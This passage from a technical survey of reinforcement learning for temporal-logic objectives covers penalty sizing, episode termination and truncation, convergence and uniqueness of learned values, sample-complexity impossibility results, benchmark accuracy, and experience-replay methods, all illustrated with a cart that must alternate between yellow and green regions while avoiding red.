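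Discounting also weakens a penalty that is many steps away. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66 per cent, of its weight. A penalty of 900 then counts for about 5.9, less than the reward for six immediate goal visits. This matters when the decision that leads to danger comes long before the danger, for example if the cart, with no brakes, starts down a long slope with red at the bottom.

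With reward-dependent discounting, the penalty shrinks with each goal visited on the way, regardless of the number of steps. It keeps its full weight if the cart visits no goals on the slope, but only about 8 per cent of that weight if the cart visits 250 goals at η = 0.99.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a bound for ordinary discounting that takes this delay into account. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once danger has become unavoidable, it arrives within H steps. After a violation, the agent pays c at every step for ever. An unsafe action can then earn at most r_max for H steps before the payments begin, and a safe one earns at least r_min at every step. The safe action is better whenever

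r_max · (1 − γᴴ) − c · γᴴ < r_min, that is, c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ is 0.99, c must exceed about 1.1 for H = 10 and about 152 for H = 500. The equivalent one-time penalties are about 111 and 15,200. A designer who does not know H can only guess how large the penalty must be.

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), shows more generally that wherever the agent can stay safe, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and any larger penalty also works without harming performance on the task. The paper adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

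These results concern agents that can avoid danger with certainty and still do their work, so they do not show that an enormous penalty is always a safe choice. When every route to the goals carries some risk, a large enough penalty leaves the cart standing still. The second case study in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* involves such a risk. A robot has to shuttle between a target and a user, but its controller carries out the intended action with probability 0.8, and every trip carries a risk of hitting an obstacle. The satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for every policy. For η close enough to 1 and any positive C, waiting in a safe place, if there is one, would be better than continuing the trips.

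### When danger becomes an escape

Termination is worth zero, which is bad news for an agent that expects to earn something and good news for one that expects to pay. Suppose a designer wants the cart to hurry and charges it 1 for every step. At γ = 0.99, a cart that never reaches a goal pays

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

If touching red incurs a penalty of 50 and ends the episode, the cart gets a higher return by driving onto red at once, because continuing the episode would lose it more than 50.

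Crashing can have a higher return than doing the task, even when the agent is able to do the task. Suppose that on the five-cell track each outstanding goal gives a reward of 1, each step has a penalty of 1, and the penalty of 50 replaces the step penalty on red. A cart that starts in the blank cell and shuttles perfectly between yellow and green has a return of −49.7. A cart that drives through yellow to red has a slightly higher return of 0 − 0.99 × 50 = −49.5, because the reward at yellow cancels the first step penalty and the crash is discounted by one step.

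When red is one step away, a penalty above 100 for touching it removes the incentive to end the episode that way, because the agent can never lose more than 100 by continuing. If red is further away, the penalty must be larger, and the bound of Thomas and colleagues gives its size. The designer can also remove the step penalty. If goals give rewards, touching red gives a penalty and everything else gives zero, the agent loses nothing by staying in the episode and has no reason to end it.

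### A starting value that makes red attractive

The Q-learning loop that Hasanbeig and colleagues print in the 2023 article can produce the same behaviour without any step cost. It starts with non-negative numbers in the table and exits as soon as the automaton enters the sink. The last step before the exit still updates an entry in the usual way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ · ( 0 + 1 · max Q(sink, a′) − Q(s, a) )

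The reward is 0, so the discount factor is 1. The update therefore moves the value of driving onto red towards the highest action value stored for the sink. But the loop never takes an action in the sink, so the sink's values stay at their starting values.

Let every entry start at 25, with r_p = 1 and η = 0.95. A loop that satisfies the formula is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the entries for good actions fall towards 20 as the cart learns. The entry for driving on to red never changes because its target is also 25, so a cart that follows the finished table drives straight to red.

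High starting values are a common way to encourage exploration. The agent tries an untried action because its entry is high, and a disappointing result then lowers the entry. At the sink, no such result ever lowers the entries, so they stay high. A lower starting value does less harm but is still unsafe. If every entry for the sink starts at 5 and a wall blocks the way to green, driving on to red looks worth 5, although its true value is 0.

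Letting the episode continue in the sink would not correct this. Every step there has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1, so updates would only copy values between the sink's entries. (With an ordinary discount factor below 1, the entries would shrink towards 0.) The true return is the same whether the episode continues with zero reward or terminates, but the learned table matches it only if the program sets the sink's value to 0, either by starting those entries at 0 or by using the reward alone as the target whenever the next state is the sink. The error does not appear when the whole table starts at 0.

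The neural network version in the 2020 paper has the same gap. Its printed target adds the discounted value of the next state even at the end of an episode. Each automaton state has its own networks, so if training stops on arrival at the sink, any network for the sink keeps its random initial weights and adds an arbitrary value to the target.

### Running out of time

An episode can also end because it has reached a step limit, which is called truncation. A satisfying run of the cart never ends, so every successful training episode is truncated, even though the cart would have gone on visiting goals.

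Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) analyse the difference in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the limit is part of the task, they recommend including the remaining time in the agent's state. If it exists only for the convenience of training, the learner should still count the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped. The cart's limit is of the latter kind, so the targets for the last step are:

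| Why the episode ended | Target for the table entry |
|---|---|
| The cart touched red, no penalty | 0 |
| The cart touched red, penalty C | −C |
| The step limit ran out | reward + discount factor × best entry in the new state |

The loop printed in the 2023 paper applies the last rule whether an episode ends at the step limit or in the sink, but the rule is correct only at the step limit. Setting the future value to zero at the end of every episode would correct the sink case but make the step-limit case wrong.

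This second mistake can be expensive. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, η is 0.99, and the program treats the limit as termination. Counted from the start, the safe corridor yields 50 goal visits and the risky one 100, if the cart survives the entrance. Their values are

safe: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

risky: 0.9 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 0.57

The correct values are 1 and 0.9. Reward-dependent discounting had removed the preference for the fast and dangerous route, but treating the limit as termination brings that preference back.

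Longer episodes help, but the length needed depends on η. With 4,000 steps and a goal every second step, a satisfying run has a value of almost exactly 1 at η = 0.99. At η = 0.9999, its value is only 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. So raising η to reduce the error from failing runs increases the error from truncation, unless the program handles truncation correctly.

The loops printed in the 2019 and 2023 papers set the stopping rule's step counter to zero once, before the first episode, and never reset it. Taken literally, a limit of 4,000 would allow only 4,000 steps in all of training. The text of the 2019 paper makes clear that the limit applies to each episode, so the missing reset is a printing error.

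The other trap is in a neural network method from the 2023 article. The method collects its samples in advance, restarting the environment whenever the agent receives a positive reward or goes a set number of steps without one. This is adequate for a task with a single destination, but it would end each of the cart's episodes at the first goal, so the samples would contain nothing about the journey from yellow to green. Hasanbeig and colleagues trained the cart with a different algorithm, in episodes of up to 10,000 steps.

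### Early termination as a way to enforce limits

Outside temporal logic, several methods use termination to enforce a constraint. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that must maximise its reward while keeping its total cost within a budget. They end the episode as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and give the agent a fixed reward at that point. If this reward is low enough, the new problem has the same optimal value as the original, and the agent can solve it without handling a separate constraint.

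For the cart, each touch of red would count as 1 against a budget of 0, so the episode would end at the first touch, as it does with the rejecting sink. The low reward on termination corresponds to the penalty C. If the budget allowed three touches, the state would also have to record how many the cart had used, and the automaton would need extra states to count them.

Termination can also be a matter of chance. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, the probability that an episode ends at a given step depends on the total cost x that the agent has run up so far:

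probability of termination = 1 / (1 + e^(b − x))

The constant b sets the probability of termination when there have been no costs. With b = 5, this probability is 0.7 per cent per step, rising to 50 per cent at a total cost of 5 and 95 per cent at a total of 8. After termination, the agent receives no reward. Because the probability depends on the whole history, it cannot be predicted from the agent's current position alone.

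Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) apply random termination to walking robots in *CaT: Constraints as Terminations for Legged Locomotion Reinforcement Learning*. Each violation, such as too much torque in a joint, ends the agent's future rewards with some probability. The calculation multiplies all later rewards by 1 minus that probability. Three steps with a probability of 0.2 each leave 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the rewards that follow. The method needs only small changes to standard learning algorithms, and the researchers tested it on a real four-legged robot that had to cross obstacles.

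Gradual termination suits limits that a robot may exceed slightly and briefly. It does not express □¬u, because the cart would still drive briefly over red if the reward from the goals beyond it outweighed the discount. To match the formula, the termination probability has to be 1 the first time the cart touches red.

With all these methods, the agent learns about danger by encountering it. Hasanbeig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this is impractical for most physical systems, which may break before they have explored anything useful. A penalty cannot prevent the first crash, because the agent learns of the penalty only by receiving it. Preventing that crash requires some prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous and a way to block them.

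## Whether learning converges and how much experience it needs

A reward scheme determines which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy from experience. Q-learning can fail to find it even with unlimited training if the scheme does not discount ordinary steps. When Q-learning succeeds, the convergence theorems do not establish how long it will take.

### Conditions for convergence

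Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a learning algorithm converges in the limit if the value of its current policy tends to the best achievable value with probability 1. Q-learning does this for discounted rewards. On the product of environment and automaton, the standard conditions are:

- The product has finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
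- The reward and the next state depend only on the current product state, the action and chance. The state must therefore include the outstanding goals.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each table entry have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The discount factor is below 1.

The condition on learning rates lets an entry move as far as necessary while its random fluctuations shrink to zero. A rate of 1/n at the n-th update meets this condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not. With that constant rate, if an action leads to a value of 1 nine times in ten and to 0 otherwise, its entry keeps fluctuating around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

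An agent cannot try everything infinitely often in a single run if the environment has states from which it cannot return. A cart that has touched red can no longer practise going from yellow to green, because the automaton stays in the sink. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore repeatedly return the agent to its initial state. With these resets, and some random exploration that never stops, the cart keeps revisiting every state it can reach within an episode. But if episodes last 100 steps and green is 150 steps from the start, the cart never reaches green in training, however many episodes it runs.

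The condition on the discount factor ensures that the table has only one possible limit. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, then after a full round of updates with exact expected targets they differ by at most γd, because γ multiplies the only part of the target that comes from the table. Repeating the updates shrinks the difference towards zero, so all starting tables lead to the same result.

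This contraction weakens as γ approaches 1. Reducing an initial error to one per cent of its size takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99 and about 46,000 at 0.9999. Kazemi and colleagues cite slow convergence and possible instability as reasons to avoid discounting in tasks that never end.

### Loops in which any value fits

Because reward-dependent discounting leaves ordinary steps undiscounted, it removes the contraction wherever the agent earns no reward.

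Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show the consequence with three states. From the start, one action leads to a state that earns a reward at every step for ever, and the other leads to a state that earns nothing for ever. The Bellman equation says that a state's value equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For the two loops it reads

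rewarding loop: V = (1 − η) + ηV, so V = 1

empty loop: V = 0 + 1 · V, so V = V

Any number solves the second equation. The true value is 0, but a table that assigns 2 to the empty loop also satisfies every equation, and an agent that follows that table chooses the wrong action.

For the cart, the empty loop could be a ditch beside the track. Suppose the only action there is to spin the wheels, and its entry starts at 1. Each update is then

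Q ← Q + μ · (0 + 1 · Q − Q) = Q

The entry stays at 1 regardless of the learning rate, the amount of exploration, or how often the cart tries the action.

The false value also spreads to the states before the ditch. If a slippery stretch leads to a safe loop with probability 0.6 and to a ditch of value c with probability 0.4, the stretch has the value 0.6 + 0.4c. This is 0.6 when c = 0 and 1 when c = 1. With c = 1, a user who reads the value as a satisfaction probability would conclude that the cart always succeeds from that stretch.

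Xuan and colleagues point to four earlier works that allow ordinary steps to be undiscounted, including a 2023 article by Hasanbeig and colleagues. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that Q-learning converges to a unique limit under mild assumptions on the learning rate. They support this by citing results on state-dependent discount factors, but those results require contractive updates, and the updates are not contractive under the discounting the article suggests.

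### When the solution is unique

Xuan and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for a fixed policy. It concerns sets of states that the agent can never leave under that policy and in which it can get from any state to any other. Call such a set rejecting if it contains no rewarded state. The Bellman equation then has the true value as its only solution if either

- the discount factor at ordinary steps is below 1, or
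- it equals 1 and the solution must be 0 in every rejecting set.

In the undiscounted case, the proof starts with the rewarded states. For each of them, one can compute the probability of each possible next rewarded state, however many ordinary steps lie between. Each visit to a rewarded state discounts by η, so the equations linking the values of these states are contractive and have one solution. The value of any other state is the average of the values of the rewarded states it may reach first, weighted by the probability of reaching each, with runs that end in a rejecting set counted as 0.

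A program that knows the rejecting sets can set their values to 0. A model-free learner does not know them, but it can start the whole table at 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that this works for dynamic programming, which updates all values in rounds using known transition probabilities. Inside a rejecting set, the updates only copy zeros. Elsewhere, the discount at rewarded states eventually affects every state from which the agent can reach one. For a fixed policy, the error after k rounds is at most

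(1 − (1 − η) · bᵐ)^⌊k/(m+1)⌋

Here b is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, m is the number of unrewarded states outside the rejecting sets, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The error goes to zero, but the bound can be very loose. With η = 0.99, b = 0.5 and m = 5, it guarantees an error below one per cent after about 88,000 rounds. With m = 20, that guarantee requires about ten billion rounds.

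### Why starting at zero does not settle the matter for Q-learning

Q-learning takes the maximum over actions instead of evaluating a fixed policy, and it uses sampled outcomes instead of exact averages. Together, these two features can create a false value even in a table that starts at 0.

Suppose there are two blank cells, A and B. From A, the cart can only move to B. From B, it can go back to A or attempt a leap that lands in a safe loop with probability 0.4 and on red otherwise. Without discounting, the equations are

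V(A) = V(B)

V(B) = max( V(A), 0.4 )

The true value of both cells is 0.4, but the equations also hold if both cells have the same higher value. The uniqueness theorem does not exclude these solutions, because A and B are not a rejecting set under a policy that leaps.

With exact updates, entries that start at 0 would rise to 0.4 and stop. In Q-learning, a few lucky leaps can raise the entry for leaping to 0.5. If the cart moves back and forth between A and B while that entry is high, the entries for those moves can also rise above 0.4. Later leaps bring the entry for leaping back down to 0.4, but the entries for the two moves stay high because each is now updated toward the other's inflated value. A cart that follows this table moves between two blank cells forever, so it never satisfies the formula.

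A discount factor slightly below 1 at ordinary steps gradually removes such false values, though it also undervalues safe loops with long gaps between goals. Removing the false values is a good reason to keep the second discount factor, even though the designer has to choose one more number.

### Traps that the automaton does not register

If training ends the episode when the automaton reaches its sink and counts the future as worth 0, a violation can no longer keep a false value. The ditch still can, because the cart has not touched red there. The label is empty, so the automaton stays in "green next" as if the cart could still reach green.

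An episode in the ditch therefore runs until the step limit. The target at a step limit includes the best entry in the new state, so the false value in the ditch remains. Counting every timeout as worth 0 would correct that value but also lower the value of safe loops.

A trap can be larger than a ditch and look more promising. Suppose a one-way door leads into a hall with a yellow region but no green one. The cart earns only one reward there, for yellow, so at η = 0.99 entering the hall has a value of 0.01. If the table's entries for the hall start at 1, they stay as high as those for a loop that satisfies the formula.

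Starting entries at 0 works for places the cart can never leave and where it can earn nothing more. Those entries are updated only from each other, so they stay at exactly 0. However, the designer can then no longer use high starting values to encourage exploration. Another option is to keep the high values and discount ordinary steps slightly. At γ = 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update in the ditch multiplies the entry by 0.9999, so it takes about 46,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.01. A designer who knows where the ditch is can end the episode there with value 0, but this requires knowledge of the environment that a model-free learner does not have.

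### No sample guarantee for tasks without a deadline

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses the standard "probably approximately correct" guarantee to define how many training steps are enough. The user picks a tolerance τ and a failure rate ρ. After N sampled steps, the learned policy's satisfaction probability must, with probability at least 1 − ρ, be within τ of the best policy's. N may grow only polynomially with 1/τ, 1/ρ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must be sufficient in every environment of that size.

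They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H labels of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Not red for the next 100 steps" meets this condition. None of the three parts of the cart's formula does, since even a violation of □¬u can come arbitrarily late.

The proof compares two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. Suppose the cart is in front of two levers. Pulling a lever usually does nothing, but with probability p it moves the cart permanently. One lever sends the cart to a safe loop through yellow and green, and the other sends it to a ditch. The left lever leads to the loop in one environment, and the right lever does in the other.

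If each pull has an effect with probability p, the probability that at least one of N pulls has an effect is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in a million, this is 0.1 per cent after a thousand pulls, 63 per cent after a million and 95 per cent after about three million.

Until a pull has an effect, the learner cannot do better than guess. Whatever policy it chooses, the cart keeps pulling levers until one works, and a pull that leads to the safe loop in one environment leads to the ditch in the other. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1. The best achievable probability is 1 in both, so no policy can be within a tolerance below ½ in both. In at least one environment, the learner fails with probability at least ½ · (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below ρ, it needs

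N ≥ ln(2ρ) / ln(1 − p)

For ρ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, N is about 2.3 million. It is below three million because a learner that has seen nothing still guesses correctly half the time. For p = 10⁻⁹, N is 2.3 billion, although the environment has the same numbers of states and actions. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N that depends only on these counts, τ and ρ is large enough for every p.

The theorem also covers learners that can place the cart in any state and test any action there, so a better simulator does not remove the problem. It holds even when policies can have unlimited memory.

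To extend the argument to every formula without a fixed horizon, Yang and colleagues use runs that could still succeed or fail after any number of steps. A cart that alternates between yellow and green forever satisfies its formula, but after any number of rounds it could still touch red and fail. One can therefore build two environments in which the cart completes each round safely and then chooses between two levers. With probability p, one lever leads to a permanently safe loop and the other to red. The same calculation then applies.

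### Why a deadline changes the result

An event with a probability of one in a million matters here only because the cart has unlimited time to encounter it. If the task ended after 100 steps, the levers would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of changing the outcome, and a learner that ignored them would still be close to optimal. Ordinary discounting has a similar effect, since at γ = 0.99 a payoff of 1 behind the correct lever is worth only about 0.0001 at the start.

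For formulas with a fixed horizon H, Yang and colleagues rely on an existing algorithm. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps it needs is at most proportional to

S·A·H³/τ² + S²·A·H⁴/τ

where S is the number of product states and A the number of actions. A designer could obtain a guarantee for the cart by asking it to visit both regions every 100 steps and avoid red for 10,000 steps. This is often closer to what the user needs than "for ever". But raising H from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the two terms by a million and a hundred million, and the automaton needs more states to keep track of the deadlines.

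Yang and colleagues conjecture that the automaton-based reward schemes are learnable with guarantees if their parameters stay fixed. This is plausible when every step has a discount factor below 1. The lever example is a counterexample for schemes that do not discount ordinary steps. The correct lever is worth 1 and the wrong one 0 whatever η is, so the learner needs as many pulls as before. With ordinary discounting, the difficulty is instead in choosing the discount factor.

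They also tested 15 combinations of reward schemes and learning algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Sadigh and colleagues. In an environment like the one with the levers, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and varied the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They estimated how often each algorithm came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to come that close in 90 per cent of training runs. The results on a grid world were similar.

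Yang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they lowered p by a constant factor each time. Their theoretical minimum grows only in proportion to 1/p, from about 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The experiments are useful because they show the effect at probabilities a designer could easily encounter.

### Related impossibility results

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result in the same year. They show that no algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for the class of safety tasks, such as □¬u, or for the class of goal-reaching tasks. Their definition of this guarantee limits how many times the learner's current policy may fall short of optimal by more than the tolerance over an endless training run. Yang and colleagues point out that this theorem rules out an algorithm for the whole class, while their own theorem shows that each individual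 formula without a fixed horizon is unlearnable.

Alur and colleagues also study translations of logical tasks into discounted rewards. They call a translation robust if any policy that is nearly optimal for the rewards is also nearly optimal for the original task. They show that no robust translation exists for safety or reachability, even if the translation can change the environment as well as the reward. This matters because a learner that stops after finitely many steps usually has only a nearly optimal policy. With the levers and ordinary discounting, a policy can lose 0.0001 in discounted value and yet satisfy the task with probability 0 instead of 1.

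In 2021 it was still an open question whether any algorithm converges in the limit to the highest satisfaction probability for all LTL tasks. The 2024 paper on optimality-preserving translation presents one that does, by solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it sets no limit on how long the learner takes.

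### Guarantees that use knowledge of the environment

The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies when one sample size must suffice for all environments with the same number of states and actions. A guarantee becomes possible if the user can rule out some of these environments. Yang and colleagues cite two algorithms from 2014 that rely on such knowledge. The one by Brázdil and colleagues requires a lower bound on the transition probabilities, and the one by Fu and Topcu uses the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. In the lever example, knowing that no transition has a probability below 0.001 would reduce the minimum at ρ = 0.05 from millions of pulls to about 2,300.

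Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi bound the number of samples needed by adding a parameter called the recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy's runs settle into the repeating behaviour that determines whether they satisfy the formula. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time and the usual quantities.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because rare events make the recurrence time long. At p = 10⁻⁶, about three million steps pass before 95 per cent of runs have left the levers. As p shrinks, both this time and the sample bound grow without limit.

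Someone who built the environment may know the parameter. On the five-cell track, a round trip between yellow and green takes four steps. If each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the cart in place, the round trip takes about 4.4 steps on average. An engineer could work out a similar figure for a warehouse robot from its map and motor specifications.

A lower bound on the transition probabilities does not ensure that the cart reaches green quickly. Suppose the cart has to make ten correct moves in a row to reach green, and each move succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise sends it back to the beginning. Every transition has probability ½, yet reaching green takes 2,046 steps on average. With twenty moves, it takes about two million.

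A learner that only has samples of the environment cannot reliably estimate the recurrence time either. If three million pulls have had no effect, the levers may never work, or each pull may work with probability one in ten million. In the latter case, three million pulls would still all fail 74 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues also mention an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that gives only a best-effort guarantee. It trains for a fixed time and then reports how far its policy may be from the best. The reported gap can be 1, in which case the algorithm guarantees nothing.

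### Getting more from each step

The size of the automaton accounts for some of the experience these methods need. Shao argues that existing methods with optimality guarantees are so sample-inefficient that they can be impractical. His 2025 thesis proposes an algorithm that includes counterfactual imagining, which relies on the learner knowing the automaton even if it does not know the environment. After the cart moves from the blank cell to green, the program can work out what the automaton would have done from each of its states, so one real step updates the entries for both "yellow next" and "green next".

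With the memory vector for ten goals, a single step could update as many as 1,023 entries. These updates could offset much of the extra learning needed when the outstanding goals are recorded. They provide no information about transitions the cart has never experienced, so the number of lever pulls stays the same.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that their average-reward method converges but do not say how many steps it takes. Their assumption about the environment excludes the lever example, because the cart cannot leave the ditch. If the ditch had an exit that opened once in a million steps, the environment would meet the assumption, but the cart could still need millions of steps to discover it.

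## Results with tables and neural networks

In their 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues also report 29 experiments that test their method with limited training, whereas convergence theorems assume unlimited experience. The environments range from a 25-cell patrol grid to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### How close the learned values came

For each task, they averaged the results of ten training trials. Where the environment was small enough, they gave its full description to PRISM, a model checker that computes the highest satisfaction probability from known transition probabilities. They compared this probability with the learner's estimate, the highest Q-table entry for the initial state.

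PRISM supplied a reference value for 20 tasks. The reference is 1 for 14 of them, and the average estimates for these lie between 0.947 and 0.995. The other six are versions of Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice. The agent must reach a goal in versions 1 to 3, and visit four regions in order while avoiding unsafe ones in versions 4 to 6.

| Task | Environment states | Learned estimate | PRISM | Episodes |
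|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen-lake-1 | 120 | 0.949 ± 0.050 | 0.9983 | 400 |
| frozen-lake-2 | 400 | 0.971 ± 0.024 | 0.9982 | 2,000 |
| frozen-lake-3 | 1,600 | 0.969 ± 0.019 | 0.9720 | 5,000 |
| frozen-lake-4 | 120 | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.9728 | 2,000 |
| frozen-lake-5 | 400 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.9722 | 7,000 |
| frozen-lake-6 | 1,600 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.9467 | 5,000 |

The estimate for frozen-lake-3 is only 0.003 too low. For frozen-lake-5, the learned value implies a failure rate of 26.5 per cent, while the best policy fails 2.8 per cent of the time. The size of the environment does not explain the difference, because frozen-lake-6 has four times as many states and its estimate is almost exactly right. Without a model checker, a user could not have known which of these estimates to trust.

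The caption describes the figures after ± as standard errors, but the two largest are too large for that. The standard error of ten numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.147 if their mean is 0.735, and at most 0.120 if it is 0.846. In 11 rows of the full table, the mean and the figure after ± add up to exactly 1, so the ± may instead show the range of the trials' estimates. If so, single trials of frozen-lake-5 gave estimates from about 0.50 to 0.97.

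Some of this scatter may come from the learning rate, which the table lists as 0.9 for every Q-learning task. At that rate, one unlucky step into an unsafe state cuts a Q-value to a tenth of its size. If an action succeeds with probability 0.972 and otherwise fails immediately, and the rate stays at 0.9, its Q-value keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.15, however long training lasts.

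### Reading a learned value as a safety certificate

Rewards from runs that later fail can only make the ideal value too high, as the section on discounting showed. In this benchmark almost all the averages are too low, so learning errors must have outweighed that effect. An estimate that is too low is less dangerous, since it leads a user to reject a good controller. But a high learning rate can also leave an entry too high after a few lucky steps, so users can't rely on the estimates being too low.

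The table compares values but does not give the success probability of the learned policies. A policy can be excellent even if its values are wrong, because it only uses them to pick the action with the highest entry. If a model of the environment is available, a user can fix the policy and compute its success probability with a model checker. Otherwise, the user can test the finished policy many times. If 300 independent runs of a finite task all succeed, the failure probability is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a task that never ends, such a test covers only the part of each run that the user has time to observe.

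The benchmark also contains little evidence about endless tasks. Of the tasks the article describes, only the patrol grid and the cart have goals that the agent must revisit forever. The estimate for the patrol grid was 0.994, and the reference was 1. The table gives neither value for the cart, whose states and actions are continuous.

It does report learning speed for the cart. Training converged in 100 episodes with the generalised Büchi automaton, compared with 420 when Hasanbeig and colleagues used a Rabin automaton. These figures measure when learning levelled off, not how often the trained cart touches red. On the rest of the benchmark, the Rabin version needed 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes, and it ran out of time on five tasks.

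Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller size of their automata, but that is a weak explanation for the cart. The automaton that takes yellow and green in turn is deterministic and also works as a Rabin automaton with a single pair, so a Rabin automaton for this formula needs no more than the four states they used. Less frequent rewards could account for some of the gap, since an agent that follows such an automaton earns one reward per round instead of two.

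### Where tables stop working

The larger of two Pac-Man tasks has 4,251,000 environment states, 6 automaton states and 5 actions, or about 128 million table entries. Training took 180,000 episodes and 3,700 minutes. The estimate was 0.282, and PRISM timed out. The game starts in a position where the ghosts are likely to catch the agent, so 0.282 could be close to the best possible result, but it could also be far below it.

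A neural network replaces the table with a function that estimates values for states the agent has never visited. It can handle the cart's continuous position and speed, but it brings two difficulties.

Rewards are rare, so the network has little to learn from. If an agent that explores at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of three regions in time, it completes a round in one episode out of a thousand. When a reward does come, the algorithm has to work out which of the hundreds of earlier actions contributed to it. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, call this a substantial obstacle for every gradient-based learning method.

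The problem is worse when the agent can earn something else in the meantime. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* describes an agent that must keep visiting red, green and yellow while avoiding blue, and that also earns 1 for each visit to some small purple regions. The agent maximises R + λV, where R is the ordinary return, V is the return from the formula and λ is a weight. The best policy puts the formula first whenever

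λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

Here R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and ε is the gap between the highest V and the next highest V of any policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. But a large λ does not help an agent that has never completed a round, because the reward it multiplies is still zero. In the experiment, the trained agent collected purple rewards and ignored the formula.

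The other difficulty is how to represent the automaton's current state in the network's input. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried numbering the states and one-hot encoding, which gives each state its own input that is 1 when the automaton is there and 0 otherwise. Both performed poorly. They attribute this to the network learning from such inputs as if automaton states were related in ways they are not. This explanation is convincing for numbering, which places state 2 between states 1 and 3, but less so for one-hot encoding, which places all states equally far apart. They mention the comparison in a footnote, without giving figures.

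### One network for each automaton state

Their solution is to give every automaton state its own networks. For the cart they used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses the action and another (the critic) estimates its value. Each automaton state has an actor, a critic, a slowly changing copy of each, and its own store of past experience. With four automaton states, the cart has 16 networks. Training goes as follows:

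1. The actor for the current automaton state q chooses a push, and the program adds some random noise to it.
2. The program reads the new label, looks up the next automaton state q′ and stores the step in the memory for q.
3. It draws a random batch of steps from that memory.
4. For each of them it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The copied networks for the next automaton state supply that value.
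5. It moves the critic for q towards the targets and adjusts the actor for q so that the critic rates its actions more highly.
6. It moves the copies a small way towards the new networks.

When the cart reaches yellow and the automaton changes state, step 4 passes the value of being ready to go to green back to the networks that steer towards yellow.

In the version that learns from a fixed set of samples, Hasanbeig and colleagues train the networks in reverse order, from those for accepting states to those for the initial state, so that values spread backwards through the whole task in fewer rounds.

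Separate networks keep what is learned in one automaton state from being wrongly applied in another, but they also prevent useful sharing. The pole falls the same way whether yellow or green comes next, yet each actor has to learn to balance it from its own experience. The number of networks also grows with the automaton. The rover task with 13 automaton states needs 52 networks and took 17,000 episodes.

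### Replaying a step under other automaton states

Voloshin and colleagues reduce this waste with counterfactual experience replay. Because the automaton's state has no influence on how the cart moves, the program can construct several training examples from one real step:

1. Record the environment state s, the action a and the new state s′.
2. Pick an automaton state q̃, which need not be the one the automaton was really in.
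3. Look up where the automaton goes from q̃ when it reads the label of s′, and work out the reward.
4. Store the result as if it had happened, and repeat for the other automaton states.

Shao and Kwiatkowska used the same idea in 2023, and the previous section described its effect on a Q-table. With one network per automaton state, every step the cart takes would go into all the memories, so each actor could learn to balance the pole from all of the steps.

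The technique is especially useful for automata with jumps. Suppose the task is ◇□y and the cart rolls into yellow and stays there, but never takes the jump to "committed to yellow", so the real run gets no reward. The program can insert the jump at the moment the cart came to rest, which turns the same movements into an example of success.

Voloshin and colleagues report better performance in discrete and continuous environments, with Q-learning and policy gradient methods. But as with a Q-table, replay cannot supply movements the cart has never made.

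### Rewarding progress around a cycle

Cycle experience replay, abbreviated CyclER, pays the agent for partial progress. It chooses which automaton transitions to reward as follows:

1. Before training, a search through the automaton lists every path from the initial state to an accepting state, and every cycle from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out those that contain a smaller loop.
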